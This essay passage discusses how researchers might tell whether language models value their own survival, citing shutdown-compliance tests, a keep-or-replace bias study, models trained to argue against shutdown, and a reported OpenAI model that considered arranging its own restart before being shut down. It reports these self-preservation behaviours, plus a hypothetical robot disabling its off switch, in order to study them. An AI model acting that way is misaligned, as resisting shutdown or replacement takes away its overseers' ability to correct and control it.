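The first change helps expose ambiguity, while the other two are better at distinguishing a machine that cares about its task from one that cares about itself. In DeepMind's simple scenarios, according to the forum post, the models complied 100% of the time if their instructions didn't conflict. That counts against strong self-regard, but a model could still care a little about surviving and more about following instructions. The last row also assumes that the model has no larger goal. A model that wanted to help future users would have an instrumental reason to stay on after finishing today's task.

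Detecting weak self-regard requires a situation where obedience doesn't determine the choice. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model recommends whether to keep an AI system or replace it with a newer one, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the candidate replacement. The test counts how often the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second. A model biased against change in general would recommend keeping the old system both times, so it wouldn't be counted. The bias was strongest when the two systems differed in performance by less than 2%. With so small a gap, the model can justify keeping the old system in the first role by citing the disruption of an upgrade, and replacing it in the second by citing the improvement.

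A machine that cared only about its users would have no reason to change its advice. But employees and job applicants also argue in these ways, and the model may be imitating them. Researchers could check by asking it to speak for some other system. If it favours whichever side it speaks for, it is biased in the way an advocate is, which is little evidence of self-regard.

As with GPT-8's story about quantum gravity, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on example answers that treated their continued operation as worth preserving and argued against shutdown by citing lost context, working relationships and unfinished work. In one of the 36 test scenarios, a trained model argued for its own preservation clearly enough to score 8 out of 10, though it did not refuse or deceive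 anyone. Its trainers had supplied the argument about unfinished work, even though it sounds like instrumental reasoning. The experiment also shows that ordinary training can make a model defend its own existence, so the next model may behave differently from the last.

Scores for the strength of the behaviour don't show its motive either. The scale in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives 3 or 4 to conduct that looks more like normal reasoning about continuing a task than deliberate self-preservation, and 8 to 10 to strong, deliberate and possibly deceptive self-preservation. A delivery robot that secretly disabled its off switch could score in the top range even if its only goal was to deliver parcels.

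A recent case at OpenAI shows that a machine's motive can be hard to identify even with a record of what it considered. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes an internal model that was working as a research assistant when it read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not misalignment, though a model that prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse.

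The handover notes suggest concern for the work, since a conscientious employee leaves such notes for whoever comes next. But they would also have helped the same model resume the work later. Researchers could repeat the episode and tell the model that a different system will take over. If it writes equally good notes and doesn't try to restart itself, it probably wrote the original notes for the sake of the work.
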